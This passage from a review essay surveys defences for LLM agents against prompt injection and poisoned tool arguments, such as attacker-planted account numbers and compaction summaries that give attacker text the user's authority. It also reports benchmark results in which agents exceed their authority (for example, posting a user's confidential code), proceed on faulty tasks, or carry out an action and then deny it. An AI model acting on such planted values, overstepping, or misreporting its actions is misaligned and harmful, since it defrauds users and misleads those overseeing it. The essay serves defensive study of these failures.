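| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 1 of 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 3 of 27 |

The 100% security score is much less impressive given the last column, which shows that these models resisted nearly all the attacks without help. PACT had only one to three attacks to stop on each model. The task completion rates are better evidence because each is based on 97 tasks. Agents finished 8 to 15 more tasks with PACT than with CaMeL. Compared with no defence, they finished 8 fewer tasks with Qwen-max, 13 fewer with GPT-4o-mini and only 4 fewer with Qwen2.5-72B when using PACT.

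Automatic labelling remains the weak point. On 20 real tools, PACT assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and the right provenance to 77.4%. How much an error matters depends on its type. In a simulation with half of all roles wrong at random, PACT still blocked 88% of attacks and allowed 72% of legitimate actions. It blocked only 40% of attacks when the researchers labelled every target as content. Labelling all content as targets made it block every attack, but also 60% of legitimate actions. This suggests that most of the risk in these scenarios comes from recipients and other destinations, although the researchers designed them that way.

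PACT also ran for seven days on 280 tool calls, after 75 minutes of setting up the contracts. It stopped all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls. That is encouraging for routine work, but 13 attacks are too few to establish a low failure rate.

### Parameter poisoning

In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) study attacks that leave the agent's action alone but change one of its values, which they call parameter poisoning. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a supplier, and an attacker's note in the transaction history mentions a different account number. The agent makes the payment but sends it to the attacker, although the bank's record of the supplier never changed. Many attacks in AgentDojo instead try to make the agent do something new, such as send money during a task that involves no payment.

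Their defence, AuthorityFlow, works in three steps.

1. It divides each tool's output into pieces that have one origin, so that the bank's payee record is separate from a note that anyone could have written. From the user's request, it decides which pieces can settle which facts. It then freezes these decisions, so that text the agent reads later can't change them.
2. When the agent proposes a call, AuthorityFlow traces each important argument back through the facts it depends on to the text that supplied them.
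3. It accepts the argument only if the text really supports the value and comes from a piece with authority over that fact. A customer review might clearly state a location, for instance, but have no authority to determine where an event takes place.

To test it, the researchers extended AgentDojo with FactAuthBench, a set of 144 pairs of cases. Each pair contains the same task with and without the attacker's information. An attack succeeds if the attacker's value appears in a call the agent carries out.

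| Defence | Qwen3.6-27B: tasks completed without an attack | Qwen3.6-27B: successful attacks | GPT-4o: tasks completed without an attack | GPT-4o: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.28% | 93.06% | 81.94% | 57.64% |
| Spotlighting | 92.36% | 69.44% | 84.72% | 59.72% |
| AuthorityFlow | 82.64% | 9.03% | 73.61% | 5.56% |
| CaMeL | 43.75% | 0.69% | 39.58% | 2.08% |

Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model treats it as data and ignores any instructions in it. That gives little protection here, because a false account number is data rather than an instruction. Newer models that have learned to resist injected instructions may also have little protection against false values. In this test, the newer Qwen model used the attacker's value more often than GPT-4o did.

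On the Qwen model, AuthorityFlow reduced successful attacks from 134 to 13, and the number of tasks the agent completed fell from 130 to 119. With CaMeL, only one attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 63 tasks. A company that moves large sums might accept that trade-off, while someone who wants help with a calendar probably wouldn't.

Stopping a poisoned call also doesn't finish the user's task. Under attack, the agent with AuthorityFlow completed only 27.08% of tasks. Adding a step that uses AuthorityFlow's findings to propose a better value raised this to 58.33% without changing the number of successful attacks.

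The experiments support the idea that authority depends on the request. When the researchers gave each source a fixed level of authority, the agent completed only 59.72% of tasks when it was not under attack. When they ignored authority altogether, 62.50% of attacks succeeded. However, AuthorityFlow uses a language model to judge authority, and its results depend on which model is used. When Llama-3.3-70B replaced Qwen3.6-27B, 24.31% of attacks succeeded.

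Wang, Ma and colleagues define the attack to include recipients, amounts, locations and other arguments, but they report only totals, so any number of the 13 remaining attacks could involve recipients. Fan and colleagues don't separate their AgentDojo results by argument either. Since money is usually easier to recover from an honest supplier than from a thief, two defences with the same attack rate could lead to very different losses.

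### Wrong values without an attacker

Provenance checks can also catch ordinary mistakes. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) give the example of an agent that enters 300 dollars when the user asked it to transfer 30. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, would block the payment because nothing in the conversation supports the higher amount. But it would accept 1,700 dollars for two months' rent if the user had said that the rent was 850 a month.

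ProvenanceGuard makes a distinction similar to PACT's. A recipient must be traceable to the user's request or to earlier results, while the agent can compose the body of a message itself. The system also stops an action if the user's request allows another reasonable interpretation. For example, a user who says "handle it" about a payment request might want to pay or refuse.

The researchers tested 11 language models as checkers. On 62 recorded office tasks in which an agent had done something wrong, the models missed 32.4% of the errors on average when asked only whether the action was right, while ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7%. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer successful tasks, 13.0% instead of 31.2%. On 148 other recordings, mostly of agents acting on incomplete requests, it reduced the share of missed errors from 44.3% to 2.1%. This larger improvement therefore comes mainly from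 noticing incomplete requests, and the office-task result better indicates how well ProvenanceGuard catches wrong values.

### What CaMeL can check

CaMeL uses two language models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026). The first turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short program, before either model reads any outside text. The second reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material and extracts the values the plan needs, but it can't use tools or change the plan. Fan and colleagues describe CaMeL as a defence that judges whole calls, which doesn't match this design.

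An ordinary program called the interpreter then carries out the plan. It records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small piece of code that allows or blocks the call based on which tool is called, its arguments and their records. In the email example, the plan would be to fetch the page, summarize it and send the summary to boss@company.com. An instruction hidden in the page could alter the summary but couldn't add a step or change the address.

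The address is vulnerable if the plan takes it from outside text, for example by asking the second model to find Bob's email address in a set of messages. A policy can then require a trusted source for the recipient and accept any source for the body. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of such systems, includes a policy that instead requires a trusted subject and body but lets the recipient come from an untrusted email. Both policies treat arguments separately, so CaMeL isn't a flat monitor and the separation theorem doesn't apply to it. PACT adds a standard set of roles and a way to assign them automatically, so developers don't have to write each policy by hand.

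CaMeL's separation of planning from reading protects the agent even without strict policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, ran its tests with a trivial policy and relied on this separation. The separation probably also explains much of CaMeL's difficulty with ordinary work. For example, if a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email, the planning model has to write the plan without having read them.

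CaMeL also checks its policies one call at a time, so it may not catch a forbidden step until the agent has done most of the work. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the entire plan before it starts. One of their example rules forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source.

### A permitted source for each argument

Trust levels can be too coarse to distinguish between outside sources that share the same level. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a flight and a hotel for a conference. An attacker has added an offer with the flight code EVIL-123 to a hotel listing. The flight search and the hotel search both return text from other companies, but only the flight search should supply a flight code.

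The AuthGraph system compares two graphs. The first shows which tools the agent should use and which source can supply each sensitive argument. A language model draws up this graph from the user's request and the list of tools, without seeing any outside text. The second graph shows what the agent did. A booking that uses EVIL-123 should fail because that value doesn't appear in the flight search results.

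The last step seems to have a gap. When AuthGraph finds no exact match, a language model decides whether to approve the value. Under the published prompt, the model must approve it unless it can quote an injected instruction from the permitted source. The flight search contains no such instruction, so on a literal reading the model should approve EVIL-123. The check did work in the AgentDojo tests, where removing it raised the attack success rate with GPT-4o from 1% to 18%. But poisoned values without any injected instruction would be a harder test.

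AuthGraph completed more tasks than CaMeL, as the other new systems did. The percentages in this table are tasks completed without an attack.

| Test | No defence | CaMeL | The researchers' own system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues: AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% (PACT) |
| Wang, Li and Tian: AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 73% | 48% | 69% (AuthGraph) |
| Wang, Li and Tian: AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 79% | 53% | 76% (AuthGraph) |
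| Wang, Li and Tian: AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53% | 0% | 51% (AuthGraph) |
| Wang, Ma and colleagues: FactAuthBench, GPT-4o | 81.94% | 39.58% | 73.61% (AuthorityFlow) |

AgentDyn is a newer set of more open-ended tasks, in which an agent often has to decide what to do next after reading something. CaMeL completed none of them. The first two rows use the same model and the same 97 tasks, yet CaMeL's result differs by 17 percentage points. Figures from different studies are therefore not comparable, and AuthGraph's 69 against PACT's 46 does not show that AuthGraph is better. All these tests come from researchers who were proposing a rival to CaMeL.

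### Learning from earlier runs

The systems described so far get their rules from tool descriptions, the user's request or a developer. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) instead learns the usual sources of each argument from an agent's earlier runs. A classifier compares each new action with past behaviour and allows it, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. For ambiguous actions, the system checks sensitive values against a list from earlier legitimate runs, and a language model decides any cases that remain unclear.

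An example from the Agent-Sentry paper shows why a list of approved recipients can be too weak. In some tasks the user wants to email Lily, and in others an attacker wants the agent to email her. Progent, an earlier system that checks values against written rules, must either allow her address in both cases or block it in both. Agent-Sentry can also consider that in the attack her address came from a tool's output and the user never asked for an email.

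In its headline result, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but the researchers built its rules from the same runs they tested it on. When they held some runs back for testing, it blocked 93.2% and allowed 87.1%, which is a fairer estimate for new tasks. CaMeL blocked 99.3% and allowed 31.0%.

The record of sources is another weakness, because Agent-Sentry relies on the agent to report where each value came from. An attacker who misleads the agent could also corrupt these reports. The system catches some false reports by comparing them with the text of earlier results. In CaMeL, the interpreter keeps the record, so the model can't misreport it.

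Most of these systems can only allow or block an action. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the proposed action with an alternative. In its example, the user asks the agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the document also contains the line "transfer to account C instead". The amount can come from the invoice, but the recipient must come from the user. PROVISO should therefore reject the payment to C and, if the alternative is a payment to B, choose that instead. It learns from examples how to choose and has no fixed rule that forbids the wrong recipient.

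On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 0.28% of cases with PROVISO, and the agent completed 85.41% of its tasks under attack. For each task, PROVISO chose between two complete attempts that it had first run in a copy of the environment. Few real payment systems would allow such trial runs. In this test, PROVISO received the outside text mixed in with the record of each attempt, without a separate label, so the result provides little evidence about the value of tracking sources.

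In a smaller but more informative experiment with simulated payments, the user approved an invoice, and the payment records and notes disagreed with it in a quarter of cases. When the researchers prevented PROVISO from consulting its sources a second time, the success rate fell from 88.48% to 78.54%, while unsafe transfers stayed below 0.4%. Consulting the sources again therefore mainly helped the agent complete correct payments. Yan, Zhang and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat PROVISO.

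### When the permitted source is false

A check on provenance can't detect false information in a source the user told the agent to trust. Wang, Li and Tian describe a user who asks an agent to invite Alice to a software project and says her details are in a file. If an attacker has replaced her address in that file, the agent uses the right tool and the right source but invites the attacker. AuthGraph can't distinguish this from a legitimate invitation. The researchers treat such cases as the user's decision to trust the file and left two of them out of their results, though to the user they would still be successful attacks.

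This kind of delegation may be rarer in real use than in the tests. Sequeira and Iqbal criticize AgentDojo for requests such as "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill", where the account number, amount and reference all come from a file that an attacker could have changed. They expect most people to state at least one sensitive value. Their set of 5,380 recorded runs includes requests that name the account and leave the agent to find the amount. But they wrote these requests with a language model, so nobody yet knows how often real users delegate the recipient.

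These tests also don't show how the newest models would behave. Several use GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, and the more recent tests mostly use mid-sized open models. The tools are simulated, so no bank or supplier could notice an unusual payment. In the main examples, the attacker redirects something, such as an email, a transfer or an invitation. There is much less evidence about attacks that falsify amounts, dates or quantities.

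Outside text can also cause harm through an argument it is supposed to determine. If the web page in the email example contains a false claim or a link to a fraudulent site, the agent may include it in the summary. PACT would let the email through, because the body is content and the recipient came from the user. Fan and colleagues exclude such attacks from PACT's guarantee.

Invoice amounts are a common example of the same problem. PROVISO's example lets the invoice determine the amount, which the rule from Nikolaou and colleagues would forbid. Under that rule, the user has to enter every amount by hand. But if the invoice determines the amount, a dishonest supplier can write 5,000 dollars instead of 500, and the payment still has the right recipient and a permitted source for the amount. A cap of 600 dollars would stop that payment and still let the agent read the amount from an honest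 invoice for 500 dollars.

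## Experiments on turning a request into limits

Someone has to set the 600-dollar cap that would catch an inflated invoice, but people seldom give an agent such exact limits. A request like "pay this month's rent" implies one payment and a rough date but doesn't include an amount or account number. Before software can check the agent's payment, it has to work out whether an earlier message or a record specifies those values or whether the agent may choose them.

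### Conditions that the bank works out itself

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called PAuth, in which the service that carries out an action also interprets the request. Unlike an ordinary permission to make transfers, PAuth allows only the calls that the request implies, down to each value. If a user writes, "If my Citi card balance is over 1,000 dollars, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account," PAuth would allow a payment only if the balance is over 1,000 dollars, and only for a quarter of that balance, from the Chase account to the Citi card.

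1. The user signs the text of the request, and both banks receive it.
2. A language model at Chase translates the request into a short program. The model reads the request and the descriptions of the banks' tools but no emails or web pages, so an attacker has nowhere to hide an instruction.
3. Ordinary code extracts the conditions for a transfer from the program. The recipient must be the Citi account, the balance must be over 1,000 dollars, and the amount must be the balance divided by four.
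4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 dollars with a signature, so the agent can't change the figure on the way to Chase.
5. The agent requests the transfer. Chase checks Citi's signature, calculates 1,200 / 4 = 300, and accepts only a payment of 300 dollars to the Citi account. If the agent requests 301 dollars or a different recipient, Chase asks the user.

In a longer example, a user has moved house. The agent must update the user's address, change the standing order for rent to 2,200 for a new landlord, and "refund that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The request gives the amount of the refund but not the recipient. PACT would require a special certificate for a recipient taken from the bank's records. PAuth instead treats the recipient as the result of a lookup. In outline, the bank's conditions are:

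```
recent   = the user's ten latest transactions
incoming = the first of these with the user as recipient and 10.00 as amount
allowed  = a transfer of 10.00 to the sender of "incoming"
```

Suppose the ten transactions include 10.00 from account F and no other incoming payment of that size.

| Transfer the agent requests | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| 10.00 to F, after looking up the transactions | Pays |
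| 10.00 to another account | Asks the user |
| 100.00 to F | Asks the user |
| 10.00 to F, without looking up the transactions | Asks the user |

The user never named the recipient, and yet the agent has no choice about it.

The result depends on how well the program captures the request. Here the program leaves out the word "friend", so if a stranger had also just sent 10.00, the refund would go to whoever came first in the list. If that was the stranger, they would only get their own money back, but the friend would still be waiting for the refund.

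The published condition for the rent order looks like a mistake, because it searches for a standing order that already pays the new landlord. If the order still names the old landlord, the search finds nothing and the bank has to ask the user. Two of the researchers read the conditions for all 100 test tasks and judged every one faithful to the request, so either the published example differs from what they tested or such errors are easy to miss.

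### How often PAuth had to ask

Of the 100 tasks, 95 came from AgentDojo and five were new shopping tasks. The researchers tested the original wording and a version with any missing details filled in. For example, one original request is to check and update next month's rent payment, and the fuller version adds that the amount should be 1,200.

| Wording | Tasks completed without asking the user | Wrong calls stopped |
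|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Details filled in | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

The wrong calls changed a value, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. PAuth stops every call that doesn't match, so a perfect score on these calls is less informative than the 29 original tasks it couldn't authorize alone. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, did most of the translation. Three other models also made no errors on the parts they tried. Translation cost 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task.

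"Stopped" means the service asked the user, so PAuth's protection still depends on the user refusing the wrong account, although these questions should be rarer than ordinary approval prompts. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three calls, and without PAuth a user would have had to check the values in each call.

Letting the agent fill in missing details gives an attacker a new opportunity. The researchers suggest that the agent look up the missing values, add them to the request as highlighted text, and have the user confirm the result. A manipulated agent could add the attacker's address during this step. The researchers assume that users read every request carefully before submitting it.

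One of the shopping tasks is to buy the cheapest item under 80 dollars. The bank reads the 80-dollar limit from the signed request, so a shop can't raise it with a plausible explanation, as the merchant did in the attack that put an 80-dollar ceiling on a 50-dollar camera. But "the cheapest item" leaves nothing to the agent's judgement. When a value depends on a judgement that the service can't predict, PAuth inserts a placeholder that matches nothing, so a request for "a good camera" would presumably end in a question to the user. PAuth is better suited to refunds and bills, where the request and the records determine every value, than to tasks that delegate a choice.

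### Rules that change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can leave some argument values open. A language model reads the request and lists the tools the agent may use. For each argument, the model writes a fixed value, a pattern or a wildcard. Ordinary code then blocks any call that these rules don't allow.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model expands the rules to allow reading emails and posting messages. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rules to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. No rule allows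 the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

An attacker who fooled the rule-writing model might get it to add a permission for sending email. Progent therefore compares the calls that the new rules allow, A(new), with those that the old rules allowed. An update takes effect automatically only if

A(new) ⊆ A(old)

Niyikiza's tokens use the same subset test. An update that fails the test is an expansion and needs approval. The user can decide, or a setting can accept or reject all expansions.

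With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so reviewing them may not interrupt the user often.

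The subset test doesn't show whether a narrower rule is correct. If the rules allow payments to any account and a forged notice supplies an attacker's account number, restricting payments to the attacker's account counts as a narrowing and needs nobody's approval. A generated set of rules can also be incomplete from the start. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec, another rule generator, has a recall of 70.96%, so it misses nearly three in ten of the rules it should write.

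### When a summary replaces the user's words

Compressing a long conversation can remove the user's instructions, as it did with Summer Yue's instruction to wait. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that compression can also give an attacker's text the user's authority. In all 1,108 automatic compressions they recorded, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex put the summary into the conversation as a message from the user. A system that derives its rules from the latest user message then treats the summary as the request.

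The researchers tested this with a rent payment.

1. The user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
2. The notice comes from an attacker. It states a different account number as a plain fact, with no instruction to the agent.
3. The software compresses the conversation.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

They then had a language model write Progent's rules from different texts and checked whether the rules would allow a payment to the attacker.

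| Text the rules came from | Rules that allowed the attacker's account |
|---|---|
| Summary, with GPT-4o writing the rules | 290 of 320 (91%) |
| Summary, with GPT-5.5 writing the rules | 59% |
| The last message alone | All, because they left the recipient open |
| The user's own messages | None |

The request "pay this month's rent" doesn't specify a recipient, but the user had given the account number in the previous message. The summary kept that number but also listed the attacker's, and the rules based on it usually allowed payments to both. An agent running on GPT-5.4-mini under these rules paid the attacker in 33 of 80 sessions.

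The models that wrote the summaries were good at spotting injected instructions. In a separate test, two recent OpenAI models flagged the attack in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details. But they rarely flagged a false account number that looked like ordinary data. When a notice contained only the words "Rent account:" and the attacker's number, the rules derived from the summary let the agent redirect the rent in four of five live Claude Code sessions.

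A better model can't fully solve this. Let p(genuine) be the probability that a system accepts an account number from a genuine notice, and p(forged) the probability that it accepts one from a forgery. Fei and colleagues prove that for any system that sees only the text, with no separate record of who wrote it,

p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ d

where d measures how far the two kinds of text differ statistically, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. If the attacker copies the landlord's style perfectly, d is 0, and a system that accepts 95% of genuine notices will accept 95% of forgeries.

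Progent writes its initial rules once per session, so a later summary can't replace the request they came from. Fei and colleagues changed it to write new rules for each request, because agents held to the first request's rules completed only 7 of 60 follow-up tasks, compared with 41 under new rules. The 290 cases therefore come from their adaptation of Progent, not the released version.

Their finding on Progent's run-time updates does not depend on compression. In 8 of 80 sessions, the user asked only what the notice said, but after the agent read it, Progent's update added permission to pay the account named in the notice. No update added the account that the user had given. Adding the notice's account should count as an expansion of permissions, which a careful user could reject, but Progent's own scripts apply updates without asking.

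Fei and colleagues propose showing the rule-writing model only the user's own messages, which the software authenticates on arrival and copies unchanged. The agent still reads the summary. In 40 sessions under attack, the attacker succeeded seven times without this protection and never with it. The agent also completed 13 of the user's tasks instead of 9, and 19 when the software labelled the summary as a tool's output. It had completed 27 in the sessions without compression. The protection can't help a user who says "pay the account in the notice", because the notice then determines which account is paid.

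OpenAI made a simpler change on 15 October 2026, so that Codex's automatic reviewer now treats a summary as the assistant's words. When the researchers inserted a false pending payment into 33 summaries, the old version of the reviewer approved five of the payments and the new version approved none.

### Acting when a value is missing

If the agent can't determine the account number from the conversation, it should ask. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 17 models recognize such situations. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks set in simulated workplaces and services. One task in each pair is complete, and the other differs in a single detail that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing value, an ambiguous instruction or a broken tool. An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the first task and refuses or asks a question on the second, so an agent that always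 acts or always refuses scores zero.

| Model | Missing parameter | Ambiguous action | All eight kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 33.3% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 33.3% | 52.5% |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 53.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 43.8% | 19.2% | 33.0% |

The average over all 17 models is about 51% for missing parameters and 39% for ambiguous actions. Agents seem to notice that a value is missing more easily than that two different values would fit. They had the most difficulty holding back from acting when a task was faulty. Across the whole benchmark, they passed 80.6% of the complete tasks and 59.1% of the faulty ones.

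Higher stakes hardly changed how often the agents refused or asked. They did so in 63.0% of faulty tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email, and in 62.0% of those that only required a report. In 19.7% of faulty runs they went ahead, and in 17.8% they stopped without telling the user why. In another 2.6% they carried out the action and then claimed they hadn't. Three models tried to transfer 5 million dollars when they should have stopped, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

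The benchmark counts both refusing and asking a question as success, so it doesn't show how often agents asked for the missing value. Newer models may do better, though the trend was uneven. Later Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back, while later GPT-5 models got worse at it but improved at completing tasks.

A request can also state a value vaguely. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on shopping tasks with budgets. Agents spent an acceptable amount in 87% of cases when the user gave an explicit range and 85% when the user gave a maximum, but only 49% when the user said "around" an amount. In those cases they often spent too little, apparently because they read "around 50 dollars" as "at most 50 dollars".

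### Doing more than the request allowed

Agents also take actions that nobody requested. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the answer, but in the process it posts the user's confidential code to the forum from the user's account.

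The researchers deliberately left such actions possible, so the tests measure how well agents respect an instruction that no enforcement point enforces. Each task put some pressure on the agent to overstep, but the agent could always finish without doing so. It could also ask questions of a simulated user, who answered consistently and refused any proposal that went beyond the task. Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs.

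Agents completed 92% of the tasks and overstepped in 19.2% of the runs. The overstepping rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and its set-up, but was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high (19.1%). In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to overstepping more often than malicious injections did (23.5% against 17.6%), so a defence that detects only attacks would miss many cases.

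The agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often, at 45.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, at 8.3%. The agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user and 21.6% of those in which they didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, program, effort and subject area. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since some tasks may have made the limits easier to notice.

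Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. That overstates the risk in everyday use, because they built every task around a known kind of failure. But they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed other ways in which agents overstepped.

### What people say they want

Real users are less dependable than the simulated one, but surveys suggest that they do want control over particular parameters. In a survey by the trade publication PYMNTS, reported in its article *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), 52% of consumers wanted to choose how they pay when an agent lines up a $300 purchase. These consumers want to fix the payment instrument, a limit that AP2 leaves optional.

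Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Participants were more comfortable giving agents limited, low-risk access, and were stricter about sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. Some set limits in advance, while others watched the agent work or reviewed the result afterwards. They said how closely they checked depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and time pressure.

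People may also answer a survey question more carefully than a permission prompt in the middle of a working day. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) included a user study of how people decide what data an agent may use. Every permission question in the study carried a warning to be careful, which may have made the answers more cautious than everyday decisions.

### What people approve

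In Yan's experiment, participants answered questions about some of the actions before they supervised the agent, so their stated preferences can be compared directly with their behaviour. In the group that wrote standing rules, 56 overreaching actions came up for approval by someone who had earlier said the agent should never take them. Participants approved 24 of these, and 17 of the 35 people in the group approved at least one.

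The table shows how often participants approved some of the actions that went beyond the task.

| Action | Group asked about every action | Group with an automatic reviewer | Group with its own rules, when a rule said "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add travel insurance for 12 dollars | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a lounge pass for 25 dollars | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
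| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven overreaching actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Selection explains part of the results in the last column. Ten of the 35 rule-writers had banned access to private data, so the people most likely to refuse it were never asked. Selection explains much less of the lounge pass result, because 31 of the 35 had to decide on it. Yan's data can't show why they approved the pass so often.

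An approval doesn't prove that someone failed to check, since some participants may have thought travel insurance was a good idea. The rule-writers spent about nine seconds on each prompt, which is enough time to read a short description, but the experiment did not measure whether they read it. Anthropic's test with a plainly dangerous command is better evidence of inattention, since few testers could have had a good reason to approve it.

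Participants in all three of Yan's groups reported a high sense of control, including the group that let the most overreach through. Both actions that read private data went beyond the task, so a firm "never" rule would have blocked only unwanted actions, but 23 of the 35 chose "ask". They couldn't have known this in advance, and in other categories the group's "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required.

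Neither Yan nor Salerno and colleagues observed people setting a spending cap or a list of payees, the limits AP2 depends on. Yan suggests that software could propose such limits. After a user has approved several messages to one recipient, for example, it could offer a rule that allows messages to that person but still requires approval for anyone new. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may be a sign of fatigue and should not be treated as a lasting preference. Under Yan's proposal, the software would ask the user to confirm the new rule, but a user who has stopped reading prompts may approve it without reading it.

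## Experiments on the choices left to shopping agents

A shopping agent can waste money while staying within its limits, just as a 600-dollar cap stops an invoice for 5,000 dollars but not one for 550 that should have been 500. Suppose the agent keeps to the 50-dollar camera cap, the two named shops and the deadline. If a camera as good as the one it buys is available for 35 dollars, it can still waste up to 15 dollars by picking an overpriced item, choosing the more expensive shop, bargaining badly or buying too soon. Researchers have tested most of these choices, nearly always in simulated shops.

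### What a sentence or a label is worth

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much extra an agent will pay because of one sentence in a product description. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one description, and asked the model which product it would recommend. They then raised the price of the product with the added sentence until the model chose it only half the time. The table gives this price premium for headphones. Jev is a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text.

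| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| Number one, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |

On a 35-dollar camera, a premium of 12.9% is about 4.50 dollars. Paying it may be reasonable, since a product that 10,000 people bought may be a safer choice. GPT-4o also partly accounted for relevance. On a coffee machine, a recommendation from audio experts was worth a premium of only 1.9%, compared with 21.6% for one from suitable experts. But the seller writes these claims, and the agent could not check them.

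The premium also depends on how much weight a model gives to price. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, kept choosing some products even when they cost more than twice as much as the alternative, probably more because it gave price little weight than because of the sentences. The experiment used only six pairs of products in each of two categories, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models are also affected. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and found that claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" lowered their accuracy on shopping tasks by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points.

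The shop's own labels can have a larger effect. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models choose products in a mock online store. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, then calculated how much a seller could raise the price after each improvement without losing sales.

| Improvement | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
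|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the second row to the first | About 100% | About 100% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | About 33% | 67% | About 25% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

By these estimates, the "Overall Pick" label more than offset a 43% price increase for all three models, so a seller with the label could charge the buyer's cap of 50 dollars and still sell more cameras than at 35 dollars without it. Only the cap would then limit the price. A "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances of being chosen.

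The effect of a product's position on the page on shopping agents' choices may be weakening. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found the effect mainly when models used less reasoning effort, and suggest that the details displayed with a product may matter more than its position. A buyer could therefore reduce one source of bad choices by raising the agent's reasoning effort, a setting that no payment mandate controls.

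### Taking the first offer

An agent also has to decide how many sellers to consult before it buys. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents exchanged messages with agents for restaurants and contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. An order was worth a fixed dollar amount if it met every requirement and nothing otherwise, and the customer's benefit was that value minus the price.

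The agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and almost never chose the third. If the three businesses were identical, as they were in a related test of list order, taking the first offer cost the customers nothing. It would cost them money if the fastest seller charged more.

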